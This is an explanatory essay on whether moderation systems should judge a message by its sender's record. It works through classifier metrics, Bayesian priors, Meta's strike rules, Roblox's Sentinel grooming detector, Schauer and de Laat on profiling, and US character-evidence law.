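# Using a sender's past behaviour to judge a new message: accuracy, privacy and fairness

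## What it means to judge a message by its sender's record

Content moderation means deciding which messages break a service's rules and what to do about them. Social networks, Wikipedia, online games and AI chatbots all do it, and most of them handle too many messages for people to read each one, so a program usually checks them first. The program can judge a message by its words alone, or it can also consider the sender's earlier messages, warnings and bans. People disagree about whether a sentence from someone who has never caused trouble should be treated the same as an identical sentence from someone who causes it every week. Some want services to use the sender's record because it carries information. Others think a message should be judged only by its own words, and some would rather services did not collect or keep the history at all.

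### Classifiers, thresholds and how to score them

A classifier is a program that scores a message for how likely it is to break a rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the task as estimating the probability that a piece of content violates a written policy. To act on the scores, a service sets a threshold, say 0.8, and flags every message that scores at or above it. The Meta team tunes its threshold on a sample of labelled content until the flags meet a chosen target for precision, recall or cost.

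Adjusting the threshold only works well if the scores are spread out between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found that a language model that reasons in writing before it answers tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, because it has often reached a conclusion by the end of its reasoning. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 then changes very little. They got more intermediate scores by running the model several times on the same content and averaging the results.

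To see how precision and recall work, take an invented batch of 100,000 messages, of which 200 break a rule.

| | Breaks a rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 99,700 | 99,750 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that break a rule, here 150 of 250, or 60%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the classifier flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. The 100 harmless messages in the top row are false positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything, which would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.2% and an F1 of 0.004. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the classifier gets 99.85% of messages right, while a program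 that never flags anything gets 99.8%.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. If the service flagged only the 100 highest-scoring messages and 90 of them broke a rule, precision would rise to 90% and recall would drop to 45%.

The rarity in the table is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity 0.07 to 0.08%. The same report gives an average enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. These precision figures cover only content that Meta acted on, so they don't measure how much it missed.

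When a model sorts messages into more than two classes, its overall score also depends on how the class results are averaged, and the choice can make the model look much better. In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) tested a words-only model on tweets that crowd-workers had labelled hateful, offensive or neither. In one of their tests, its F1 score out of 100 was 31.0 for hateful tweets, 93.5 for offensive ones and 82.0 for the rest. The macro average, which gives the three classes equal weight, was 68.8. The micro average, which pools all the decisions, was 88.9 because more than three quarters of the tweets were in the offensive class. The model caught only about a fifth of the hateful tweets, which a reader could not tell from the micro average alone.

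### Three things that go by the name of context

Researchers use "context" loosely. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) mentions conversations, images, facts about the user and facts about the user's network as kinds of context that people have tried. Three kinds of context are easy to confuse and need separate names.

Sender history is the text a person wrote earlier. Chaudhry and Lease collected each author's latest 20 tweets, the most that Twitter's interface would return. Nobody had judged whether those tweets were harmful.

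A conduct record consists of past moderation decisions about a sender. When Meta removes a post, it may add a strike to the account, and its *Counting strikes* explains how it counts them. For most violations, Meta does not count content posted more than 90 days ago; for severe ones, the limit is four years. Several posts removed at once may count as a single strike, and all strikes expire after a year. The record therefore depends on what moderators noticed and on the counting rules, and it can contain moderators' mistakes.

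The two also differ in how much human effort they take. *Leveraging Intra-User and Inter-User Representation Learning for Automated Hate Speech Detection* (2018) criticises an earlier method for needing a history that people had already labelled, which takes a lot of work; its own model reads the user's past tweets without labels. The "user polarity" score in *User-Aware Multilingual Abusive Content Detection in Social Media* (2024) falls between the two. It is the number of a user's non-abusive comments minus the number of abusive ones, divided by the total, with a list of abusive words used to help count them. Eight harmless comments and two abusive ones give 0.6. The score resembles a conduct record, but it doesn't require a moderator to have looked at the comments. It also ignores volume, so a user with a single harmless comment scores 1, the same as a user with a thousand harmless comments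 and no abusive ones.

Conversation context is what surrounds the message, including what other people wrote. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd-workers. One group saw each comment alone. The other also saw the comment before it and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), with nine judged toxic only in context and four only without it. "Great argument!" looks like praise until one reads the comment above it, which calls somebody inherently stupid. A moderator can read this context on the page without knowing anything about the author.

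Conversation context and sender history overlap. Anuchitanukul and colleagues give an example in which annotators called a tweet toxic when they saw it alone, but harmless once they saw another tweet by the same person and understood that the swearing was about a toaster pastry. That neighbouring tweet belongs to both categories. However, a user who is happy for a moderator to read it may well object to the moderator reading a two-year-old message from an unrelated thread.

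### Where a record can enter

The most direct method is to include the sender's record in the classifier's input. Chaudhry and Lease turned every word into a list of numbers, averaged the lists for the message and separately for the author's past tweets, then joined the two averages and trained a model on the result. Current systems can take the record as ordinary text. Liu and colleagues' sample prompt gives the language model the content to judge, the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count, and a field for its recent content. Both methods combine the sender's past and the present message into one score, so it can be hard to tell how much each contributed.

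A service can instead leave the input unchanged and adjust the threshold. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, which covers its chatbot Claude, describes "enhanced safety filters" that make its detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may turn these on for users who repeatedly violate its policies, and remove them after a period with few or no violations. As a result, a prompt allowed from one user can be blocked from another.

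A sender's record can also help with triage, which determines what a human reviewer looks at first. Meta orders its review queue by severity, by how fast the content is spreading and by how likely it is to violate. The sender's record is not one of these factors, but it could easily inform the third. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020), a survey from Facebook, notes that someone who has posted violating content before "may be prone to do so more often in the future". Used this way, the record moves a message up the queue, and a person still reads the message before deciding anything.

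A platform can also wait to use the sender's record until it decides on a sanction. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings a warning. A user with two to six strikes loses particular features for a while, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike brings a one-day ban on creating content, the eighth a three-day ban, the ninth a week-long ban, and the tenth and every later strike a 30-day ban. According to the text of the European Union's Digital Services Act in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform deciding whether to suspend someone must consider at least the absolute number of manifestly illegal items within a given period and their proportion of everything the person posted. The proportion matters because, if only raw counts were used, somebody who posts fifty times a day would reach the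 heavier sanctions much faster than somebody who posts once a week, even if the same share of their posts was bad.

A person can consistently accept the use of a sender's record at one of these points and reject it at another. When penalties increase with repeated violations, the service can decide from the post alone that it broke a rule, and only then look up the sender's strikes to set the penalty. When the record affects the score or the threshold, it helps determine whether the service finds a violation at all.

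### The same words from two senders

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large that effect can be. It needs two ingredients. The prior is the probability that a message breaks a rule, estimated before anyone reads its words; here the sender's record provides it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the words are in violating messages than in harmless ones. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement:

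posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take words that are 20 times as common in violating messages as in harmless ones. The first sender breaks a rule in 0.1% of messages, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. The second sender breaks a rule in 10% of messages. The prior odds are 1 to 9, the posterior odds 20 to 9, and the probability is about 69%. With the threshold anywhere between those two figures, the service flags one sender and lets the other through for identical words. (With a threshold of 90% it would flag neither.)

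Suppose the words occur in 20% of violating messages and 1% of harmless ones, and 99 of every 100 messages on the service come from people like the first sender. In ten million messages, the words then appear in 103,781, of which only 3,980 break a rule. A classifier that uses only these words must either flag all 103,781, with a precision below 4%, or flag none. If it also uses the sender's record, it can flag just the 2,900 that come from people like the second sender, and 2,000 of those break a rule. That is a big gain, but the people who wrote the other 900 have a grievance. Their messages were harmless, yet 98,901 equally harmless messages with the same words went through because their senders had better records. For the same reason, 1,980 violating messages also went through.

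Changing the prior has the same effect as changing the threshold. *Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (2020) shows this with two simulated classes. When one class becomes more common, the best threshold between them shifts, and recomputing every probability with the new prior gives the same results as leaving the data unchanged and using the shifted threshold. Suppose the service in our example flags any message whose probability of being a violation is at least 50%. The first sender's message is then flagged only if its words are at least 999 times as common in violating messages as in other messages, while nine times is enough for the second sender's.

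A classifier that ignores the sender's record and reads only the words still has a prior, which is the same for every sender and may be a poor one. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's probabilities depend on how common each class was in its training data, unless the training procedure reweights the classes. If half the training messages broke a rule, the classifier would give the words in the example a score of 95%, whoever wrote them.

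One weak point in the calculation is the sender's rate, which a service never observes directly and has to estimate, often from a short record. Suppose a new user has written ten messages and received one strike, which was a mistake. The user's measured rate is then 10%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the service will calculate a 69% chance that the new message breaks the rules, when it should calculate 2%.

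The other is the assumption that the likelihood ratio is 20 for both senders. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this kind of situation prior probability shift, where the classes become more or less common but the messages within each class look the same as before. In reality, people use words differently. Friends may insult one another for fun, and among them rude words are a weak sign of abuse. If the ratio for the second sender were 2 instead of 20, the probability would be 18%, and the bad record would no longer be enough to flag the message at a 50% threshold. In principle, a model that reads a sender's earlier messages may learn how that person uses words as well as how often they break rules, but whether it does so in practice needs to be tested. A strike count contains no words, so it can correct the prior but not the likelihood ratio.

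## The case for using the record

Supporters of using the sender's record think it improves both parts of this calculation. It gives a better estimate of how often the person breaks the rules, and their earlier messages help a moderator understand what their words mean. Supporters add that some harms, child grooming above all, only show up across many messages, and that a clean record can protect someone from a false accusation. The gaming platform Roblox has published an unusually detailed account of Sentinel, a system that uses the sender's record to look for signs of grooming in chats.

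### Repeat offenders

If a small number of people write a large share of the abuse, a service learns a lot from knowing who sent a message. In the earlier invented batch of 100,000 messages, 200 break a rule. If 1% of users send 2% of the messages but 30% of the violations, those users send 2,000 messages, of which 60 break a rule, a rate of 3%. Everyone else sends 98,000 messages, of which 140 break a rule, a rate of about 0.14%. A message from the small group is therefore 21 times as likely to be a violation. Before reading a message, the service has roughly as much evidence from the sender's record as the words provided in the earlier example.

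The group's share of the abuse is not enough to establish this, because heavy posters can top a list of offenders simply by posting so much. If the same 1% of users also sent 30% of all messages, their violation rate would be 0.2%, the same as everyone else's, and knowing who they were would not help judge a new message.

The service also has to identify these people in advance. Knowing which users wrote the most abuse last month helps only if the same people keep doing it, and that needs evidence. Even in this favourable example, 140 of the 200 violations come from outside the group, so a service that watched only known offenders would miss 70% of the abuse. The service therefore has to use the record as a supplement to reading the messages.

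### Words that need a speaker

ROOST, an organisation that shares open-source safety tools, points out that the question "What school do you go to?" contains no personal data but would still interest a safety team. One child might ask another out of curiosity, and an adult might ask because he wants to find the child. The words are identical, so even a better classifier can't separate the two cases from the words alone. A service that can see the sender has asked thirty strangers the same question this week has a good reason to look more closely.

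A service without that knowledge has to treat everybody alike, and it will probably be strict with everybody if the stakes are high. In a post about its classifier for personal information, Roblox (2025) writes that differences in intent "are difficult to discern", so it blocks all the personal information it detects in chat by default. It loosens the restrictions only for adults and users aged 13 to 17 who have verified each other as "Trusted Connections".

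This only partly supports the case for records. Roblox does need to know something about the speaker, but it relies on age and a confirmed relationship, not past conduct. The surrounding conversation can also help. According to Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models*, version 2.0 of the classifier analyses it, and the F1 score rose from 63.41 to 90.52 out of 100. The extra context may account for only part of the gain, because Roblox also trained the new version on synthetic examples of evasion and of rare multilingual cases.

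Sender history is most useful for messages that are still ambiguous after someone has read the surrounding conversation. The question about school is an example, because each of the thirty conversations may look innocent on its own, and only a service that compares them will detect the repetition.

### Harms that take many messages

Grooming means building a child's trust in order to exploit them later. Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, says in The Republic's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* that filters that read one or a few lines of text are good at blocking profanity, but that grooming behaviour tends to "manifest over a very long period of time". ROOST likewise says that "no single message may be enough to act on", but that a pattern of borderline messages may be.

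The sample code that Roblox published with Sentinel contains five invented messages from one sender. The sender says hello, asks what the other person is doing today, asks for pictures, asks where they live, and asks whether their parents are home. A friend could send any one of these, but most parents would be alarmed to see all five from a stranger.

Bayes' rule shows how weak signals add up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a groomer, and a certain kind of personal question is three times as common from groomers as from other people. After one such question, the probability that the sender is a groomer is about 3 in 100,000. After ten, the likelihood ratio is 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049, and the probability is 37%. That figure is too high because the calculation treats each question as independent evidence, and a lonely twelve-year-old who asks one personal question will probably ask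 several. Still, the evidence does accumulate, and a service that keeps no record of earlier messages has to start from 1 in 100,000 every time.

This is probably the hardest argument for the other side to answer. Grooming, unlike an insult, is a course of conduct rather than a single message, so a service that doesn't look at earlier messages may have nothing to judge. OpenAI's safety summaries for ChatGPT rest on similar reasoning. But the argument justifies less than its supporters sometimes want. It requires comparing a person's recent messages, which AI providers' retention rules may not allow, but it doesn't require a list of old strikes.

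### A good record as protection

Using a sender's record can also help people with good records, although most discussion concerns people with bad ones. In the earlier example, people who rarely break rules wrote nearly all the harmless messages that contained the suspicious words, and a service that used the record left those messages alone.

The protection this gives depends on what the service would have done without the record. If it would have flagged the words from everybody, using the record protects nearly 99,000 harmless messages. If it would have let every message through, using the record protects nobody and creates 900 false positives.

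The two rules described earlier give good behaviour some weight, but neither makes a classifier more lenient towards someone who has behaved well for years. The Digital Services Act's proportion test applies to suspensions, and when Anthropic lifts its extra filters, the user only returns to normal treatment.

Roblox uses good records differently, to teach its Sentinel program what ordinary chat looks like. The program learns from users with no safety-related violations and a long history of positive engagement (Roblox, 2025). It picks up players' slang from them, which Roblox says reduces false positives. This benefits all users, including new ones. Roblox does not describe giving the well-behaved users any allowance when the program scores their own messages.

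There are reasons to be careful about treating individuals more leniently because of a good record. Someone who plans to groom a child can behave well for six months first, and a thief who takes over an old account also takes over its reputation. A harmless new user has no good record to rely on.

### How Roblox Sentinel works

Roblox has run Sentinel since late 2024. More than 111 million people use the platform on an average day, and they send about 6.1 billion chat messages. Sentinel captures the text in one-minute snapshots and analyses it in near real time.

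The program compares messages with two collections of examples, which Roblox calls indexes. The benign index contains a selection of chat from the well-behaved users just described. The violating index contains snippets from conversations in which human moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment and had already taken action. It has only 13,000 examples. Roblox considers the small number a strength because grooming is rare and examples are hard to come by. (Its announcement calls the benign index "positive", while its code uses "positive" for the harmful examples, which can confuse anyone who reads both.)

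To make the comparison, Sentinel turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so messages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then treats two lists as arrows and measures their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Roblox's example, "Hey, how are you?" matches the benign index and "Where are you from?" matches the violating one.

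Each message then receives a score. The documentation released with the code, Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), describes the score as the ratio of the message's similarity to the violating examples to its similarity to the benign ones, as does InfoQ (2025). The documentation adds that a score above 0.1 means the message is closer to the violating examples. That can't be true of a plain ratio, which is 1 when the two similarities are equal. The updated documentation, Roblox's *Sentinel*, lists the logarithm of the ratio among the program's outputs, which probably explains the discrepancy. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a message equally close to both indexes would score 0. If the similarities were 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio would be 1.5 and its natural logarithm about 0.41. Sentinel sets the score to 0 when it isn't confident that a message resembles the violating examples.

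Sentinel next uses the sender's history, combining the scores of a user's recent messages into one number. Offenders often hide a few bad messages among many harmless ones, which would barely move a simple average. Roblox therefore measures skewness, which is high when most of the scores are low and a few are much higher. The calculation uses the text of recent messages, and Roblox does not mention strikes or earlier bans as part of a user's score, so someone could support Sentinel and still object to a classifier that uses a conduct record.

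Finally, human analysts review the cases that Sentinel flags and decide whether each is a real threat. Roblox describes them as typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, and uses their decisions to update the examples in the indexes. The documentation calls Sentinel a "candidate generator" that puts recall before precision, which means tolerating some false positives.

### What skewness catches and what it misses

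The usual formula for skewness, which SciPy, a software library for scientific computing, also uses, has three steps. Subtract the mean from every score. Average the squares of these differences to get m₂, and average their cubes to get m₃. The skewness is then

g₁ = m₃ / m₂^(3/2)

Suppose a user has sent ten messages, nine scoring 0 and one scoring 1. The mean is 0.1, so nine scores differ from it by −0.1 and one by 0.9. The average squared difference is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09, and the average cubed difference is (9 × −0.001 + 0.729) / 10 = 0.072. The skewness is 0.072 / 0.09^(3/2) = 0.072 / 0.027, or about 2.67. It is positive because cubing keeps the sign of each difference and gives larger differences more weight, so the one high score outweighs the nine low ones.

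Now suppose five messages score 0 and five score 1. The mean is 0.5, so half the differences from the mean are −0.5 and half are 0.5. Their cubes cancel out, so the skewness is 0. This user looks less suspicious than the first user, despite having sent five times as many concerning messages.

The problem gets worse as the share of concerning messages rises. With nine high scores out of ten, the skewness is −2.67. With ten out of ten, every difference is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. An older version of SciPy returned 0 for this, and the current version returns NaN ("not a number"). Checking whether NaN is above a threshold always returns false. A user with ten harmless messages that all score 0 gets the same result, so the formula can't distinguish the worst user from the best.

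Real scores vary more than this. If a user's messages all scored between 0.6 and 0.9, the skewness could be positive or negative, depending on how the scores were distributed within that range. It would not measure how high they were overall.

On Roblox itself, Sentinel probably doesn't overlook people just because their messages are consistently concerning. Roblox says that Sentinel flags a user whose pattern shows "strong alignment" with harmful communication, or a skew moving in that direction. The first condition could catch someone whose scores are all high, but Roblox doesn't explain how it measures strong alignment.

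In the released code, however, skewness was the default in August 2025 and still is. If the function follows the usual formula, another platform that installed the library and kept the default could miss a user who has sent ten concerning messages. The function's minimum of ten scores doesn't prevent this. Version 2.0 makes the problem easier to avoid by offering six ways to combine the scores, up from two. The table compares skewness with three of the alternatives, using their ordinary definitions and ten messages that each score either 0 or 1.

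| Messages scoring 1, out of ten | Skewness | Mean of the top three | Softmax-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 9 | −2.67 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 10 | undefined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The softmax-weighted mean is an average that gives higher scores more weight. It rises steadily as the user sends more concerning messages, which is the desired behaviour here. The mean of the top three scores is high for both a user with five concerning messages and a user with ten, but it doesn't separate them. The maximum depends on a single message, so it can't show a pattern.

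These alternatives have drawbacks. The mean of the top three scores will tend to rise with activity, because a person who sends a thousand messages has many more chances of producing three accidental matches than a person who sends ten. Roblox recommends skewness when some users are much more active than others, and it works well when the share of concerning messages is constant. Ten high scores in a hundred give 2.67, the same as one in ten. But a single high score in a hundred gives 9.85, so a harmless user with one accidental match in a hundred messages can score higher than a user with ten. Skewness also ignores the size of the scores. If the one high score in ten were 0.2 instead of 1, the result would still be 2.67. Roblox says that one message is not enough to send a user to human review, so its system presumably applies some further condition.

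A service could sensibly use skewness to find people who hide a few bad messages among many harmless ones, and a weighted mean to find people who don't hide them. Ordinary filters would also stop many people in the second group if their messages were explicit. The people most likely to get past both the filters and the default setting are those who ask every stranger mildly worrying questions and say little else.

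### What Roblox's figures show

In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible attempts at child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports. Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel. The company says that Sentinel found many of these before anyone could file an abuse report. Some might have been discovered later anyway, but an earlier warning can matter a great deal in a grooming case.

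The share has since grown to nearly 70% of the child-endangerment cases that Roblox detected in the year to 7 August 2026, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. Kaufman also told S&P Global that Roblox's algorithms, without any prompting from users, flagged 75% of what the company reports to the national centre. That figure covers all of Roblox's algorithms, not just Sentinel.

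These numbers are good evidence that looking at patterns finds real cases. They don't show what share of all grooming on the platform Sentinel finds, because the percentages cover only cases that Roblox detected. A rise from 35% to 70% could mean that Sentinel got better, that other methods found fewer cases, or both.

Roblox has not published the false-positive rate either, and even a tiny rate matters on a platform this large. If Sentinel wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 daily users, it would produce about 1,100 false flags a day and 200,000 in half a year, or more than 160 for each report to the national centre. The analysts might correctly dismiss every one, but they would have to read the chats of a lot of harmless people, many of them children. The true rate could be far lower or higher.

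Roblox does publish this kind of figure for its voice classifier, which has 61% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. For Sentinel, the available result is a ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Open Source For You reports that when Roblox tried 324 configurations of version 2.0, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.894 with the default to 0.996 with the best. This suggests that the choice of settings matters a lot. However, the best of 324 attempts will look better than it is unless someone checks it on new data, and a ROC-AUC doesn't measure how many harmless users a service would flag at its chosen threshold. Version 2.0 includes a tool that calculates the false-positive rate, so any platform with its own labelled examples can now measure it.

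## The case for judging each message by its own words

Grooming is a hard case for anyone who wants to ignore the sender, but most moderation concerns single messages, such as an insult or a threat. Opponents of using the record have two objections in these cases. One is that it treats people unequally, because if two people post the same sentence in the same setting, either both have broken the rule or neither has. In the earlier worked example, the service flagged 900 harmless messages because of who sent them. Those senders could reasonably ask which words broke the rules, and the service could only answer that some of their other messages had.

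The other objection is that people should be held responsible for what they did, and a probability based on their past is only a forecast. If someone was suspended for an offence in March and the same offence makes the filter stricter for them in June, they are punished for it twice. They also can't stay out of trouble just by reading the rules, because the filter's threshold depends on a record they may not be able to see.

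The two objections sometimes lead to different conclusions. If a service lets a well-behaved user send a sentence that it would flag from a stranger, it treats the two users unequally, but it doesn't punish anyone because of a prediction. Someone who cares only about responsibility could accept that.

A moderator can accept both objections and still consider the conversation around a message. This is fair because anyone who posted the same words there would get the same treatment.

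### Schauer's defence of generalisation

Frederick Schauer, an American philosopher of law, defended judging individual cases by what is usually true of similar ones in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), with insurance as one of his examples. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he calls generalisation "the stock in trade of the insurance industry" and says most people accept it when insurers set drivers' premiums. An insurer charges a nineteen-year-old more without knowing whether that person drives badly.

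Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that every rule generalises. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids driving at 75 even when that is safe, and allows 45 even when it isn't. A restaurant's ban on dogs keeps out well-behaved dogs but doesn't cover snakes. Schauer concedes that deciding each case on all its particulars could be fairer, but he defends rules because they let people plan, save time, limit the damage from bad judgement and keep things stable.

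The responsibility objection has a good reply, at least when a program does the judging. A classifier that uses only a message's words also makes a forecast, because it gives the message a high score when similar messages, mostly by other people, broke the rule. The sender is therefore judged mostly by strangers' behaviour. Using the sender's record at least bases part of the score on the sender's own behaviour.

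The reply is weaker when a human moderator reads and understands the message. Schauer is right that even seemingly direct observation involves inference from past cases, but inferring what a sentence means is different from inferring whether its author tends to break rules. His point about planning also supports judging messages by their words, since users can predict a rule about words more easily than one that depends on their history.

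Schauer rejects false generalisations, and he thinks justice sometimes requires us to set aside even accurate ones. In 1997, for example, an American commission on airport security recommended keeping race, religion and national origin out of passenger profiles.

Judging people by their own conduct seems different from judging them by their membership of a group. *246 kinds of cheese, but just one way to eat it* (2005), a Times Higher Education review of Schauer's book, asks whether it would be unjust to ban all England supporters from international football matches because they are more often violent than other fans. Many people who would object to that ban would accept one on a supporter convicted of fighting at a match, because he chose to fight and the law-abiding supporters did nothing wrong.

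A conduct record seems to concern only one person, but a service relies on evidence about a group when it turns the record into a probability. One strike is weak evidence of how often a person will break rules in future, so the service has to estimate the rate from other users with one strike. Some of them will offend again next week and others never will, but the service assigns the average rate to them all, including a user who has learnt her lesson.

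### De Laat on Wikipedia's filters

Paul de Laat's *Profiling vandalism in Wikipedia* (2016) applies Schauer's ideas to the tools that Wikipedia's volunteers use against vandalism. The English Wikipedia then received about 90,000 human edits a day, of which roughly 8.5% were vandalism, and the volunteer patrollers could not read every edit. De Laat divides their work into selection (choosing which edits to look at) and inspection (deciding whether an edit is vandalism).

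Profiling helps patrollers choose which edits to check. A patroller who picked edits at random would find vandalism about 8.5% of the time. Patrollers using STiki, a program that puts the most suspicious edits first, commonly found it 15 to 25% of the time, even though bots had already removed the most obvious cases.

De Laat argues that choosing which edits to inspect is a matter of effectiveness, not justice, because every edit is a candidate for inspection and no sample is fairer than another. But the choice seems to affect fairness too, because inspectors make mistakes. De Laat's earlier paper, *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* (2015), puts the human error rate at about one legitimate edit in 400. Suppose patrollers inspect all of 4,000 harmless edits by one group and a tenth of 4,000 harmless edits by another. At that error rate, they will wrongly undo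 ten edits by the first group and one by the second, even though they apply the same standard to every edit they read.

His two papers judge the features in these profiles as follows.

| Feature of the editor or edit | De Laat in 2015 | De Laat in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Past warnings or blacklisting | Uncontroversial | Reasonable |
| New account | Defensible | Reasonable |
| Low reputation score | Questionable | Reasonable |
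| Country and time of day | Questionable | Acceptable |
| No registered account | Should be avoided | Should be banned from all profiling |

De Laat, then, doesn't object to using a person's own misconduct as a warning sign. His change of mind about reputation is harder to follow. The score he discusses roughly measures how much of an editor's past work later editors have kept. In 2015 he pointed out that editors can game public scores, for instance by splitting one contribution into several small ones, while secret scores make the system less transparent. The starting value is also a problem. If new accounts start at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a vandal who has ruined his score can return to 0.5 by opening a new account. If everyone starts at 0, newcomers look like vandals. The 2016 paper accepts low reputation as a warning sign without solving either problem, and any platform that scores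 its users will face both.

He rejects anonymity as a signal even though it is a good predictor. He estimates that people without accounts commit 97% of the obvious vandalism, though he says the figure is not very accurate. He argues that Wikipedia rests on a "social contract" under which people with and without accounts are equals, so the community can require everyone to register, but it can't invite people to edit anonymously and then single them out for suspicion. He would remove anonymity as a signal from the scoring programs, the filters and the patrollers' screens. He expects this to reduce accuracy only slightly because the tools use many other features, but he has no data to show it.

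A reviewer in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, complains that he gives no evidence for this contract (*AI-generated articles and research ethics; anonymous edits and vandalism fighting ethics*). People without accounts already can't create articles or vote in certain elections, restrictions the reviewer considers more serious than extra scrutiny. This is a fair criticism of the claim about Wikipedia's history. Someone could still hold that a service that invites anonymous contributions should treat them equally, but that position needs a separate argument.

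De Laat also wants to hide from patrollers some information that he allows the program to use. Huggle, another patrolling tool, marks edits with coloured squares. The square is grey if the editor has no account, and green, yellow, orange or red for warning levels one to four. The program has already counted those warnings when ordering the queue, so a patroller who reacts to the colour may count them again. Suppose an edit's other features give a 20% chance of vandalism, or odds of 1 to 4, and a past warning multiplies the odds by four. The correct odds are 4 to 4, or 50%. A patroller who multiplies by four again gets 16 to 4, or 80%.

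De Laat, following Schauer, calls this "overuse". He proposes keeping the warnings in the score but showing patrollers only the edit and the editor's comment on it. The Signpost notes that he doesn't seem to have tested whether patrollers really overuse the colours. Hiding the colours would take little effort, though, and would make double counting much harder.

Wikipedia has since changed how it displays anonymous editors, though not in the way de Laat proposed. Edits by logged-out users on the English Wikipedia now appear under names such as "~2025-01234-78" instead of an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Administrators and some others can still see the addresses (The Signpost, 2025). The change gives logged-out editors more privacy, but a patroller can still tell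 from the name that they have no ordinary account. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) came closer to de Laat's proposal in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. They trained some versions of a vandalism model without information about the editor, because such information can introduce bias.

### Character evidence in court

American courts restrict what a jury may conclude from a defendant's past. Under Rule 404(b) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2023), a prosecutor may not use an earlier crime to show that the defendant has a bad character and therefore probably committed this one too. Lawyers call this propensity reasoning. The prosecutor may be able to use the earlier crime for another purpose, such as proving intent, a plan, knowledge, identity or the absence of a mistake.

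The official notes to the rule against character evidence quote two different reasons for it. California's Law Revision Commission thought such evidence had little value and would tempt a jury to "punish the bad man" whatever the evidence showed. The Supreme Court said in 1948 that courts exclude it "despite its admitted probative value", because it causes confusion, surprise and prejudice. The Court's reason is more useful for moderation, because people who oppose using a sender's record don't have to claim that it is uninformative, only that using it does more harm than good.

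Several of the exceptions have close parallels in moderation:

- *Plan.* An adult who asks thirty children which school they go to appears to be carrying out a plan. The earlier messages are evidence of what he is doing now.
- *Intent and absence of mistake.* A user posts someone's home address and says it was an accident. That is hard to believe if moderators removed the same address from his posts twice last week.
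- *Knowledge.* A previous warning shows that the user knew the rule. This matters if the penalty is higher for breaking it knowingly.
- *Identity.* A new account that uses the same unusual phrases as a banned one may belong to the same person.

Rule 406 also lets courts consider habit, which the notes describe as a regular response to a specific situation, such as always taking a particular staircase two steps at a time. An account that answers every post by one journalist with the same coded insult has a habit in this sense, but an account with four strikes for assorted rudeness does not.

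The exceptions for intent and plan don't cover a classifier that raises a message's score because its sender has strikes, or a service that lowers the threshold for such senders. Both use past violations to infer that a new message is probably a violation, which is propensity reasoning. A service may have good reasons to do this, but it can't justify the practice by comparison with those exceptions.

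The law is also more willing to admit evidence of good character. A criminal defendant may offer it, although the prosecutor may then reply with evidence of bad character. The notes justify this "mercy rule" by the government's much greater resources. A user who appeals against a large platform's decision is at a similar disadvantage, so the platform could let her cite a clean record even if it never uses a bad record to find a violation. This would satisfy the responsibility objection but not the equality objection.

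In practice, the ban on propensity reasoning is weaker than it sounds. *Character Assassination*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, says that lawyers use Rule 404(b) every day to bring a defendant's other misdeeds into criminal trials. A moderator who wanted to read someone's history could likewise nearly always say it was relevant to intent. According to notes reproduced by Federal Evidence Review, Congress added special rules in 1994 on similar acts in cases of sexual assault and child molestation. These rules give the past a larger role in the area of American law closest to grooming.

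The comparison is also limited because courts worry that jurors will give an old crime too much weight, whereas engineers can test how much weight a classifier gives to a strike and correct it. This addresses the worry about prejudice, but not the objection that the strike should have no weight at all.

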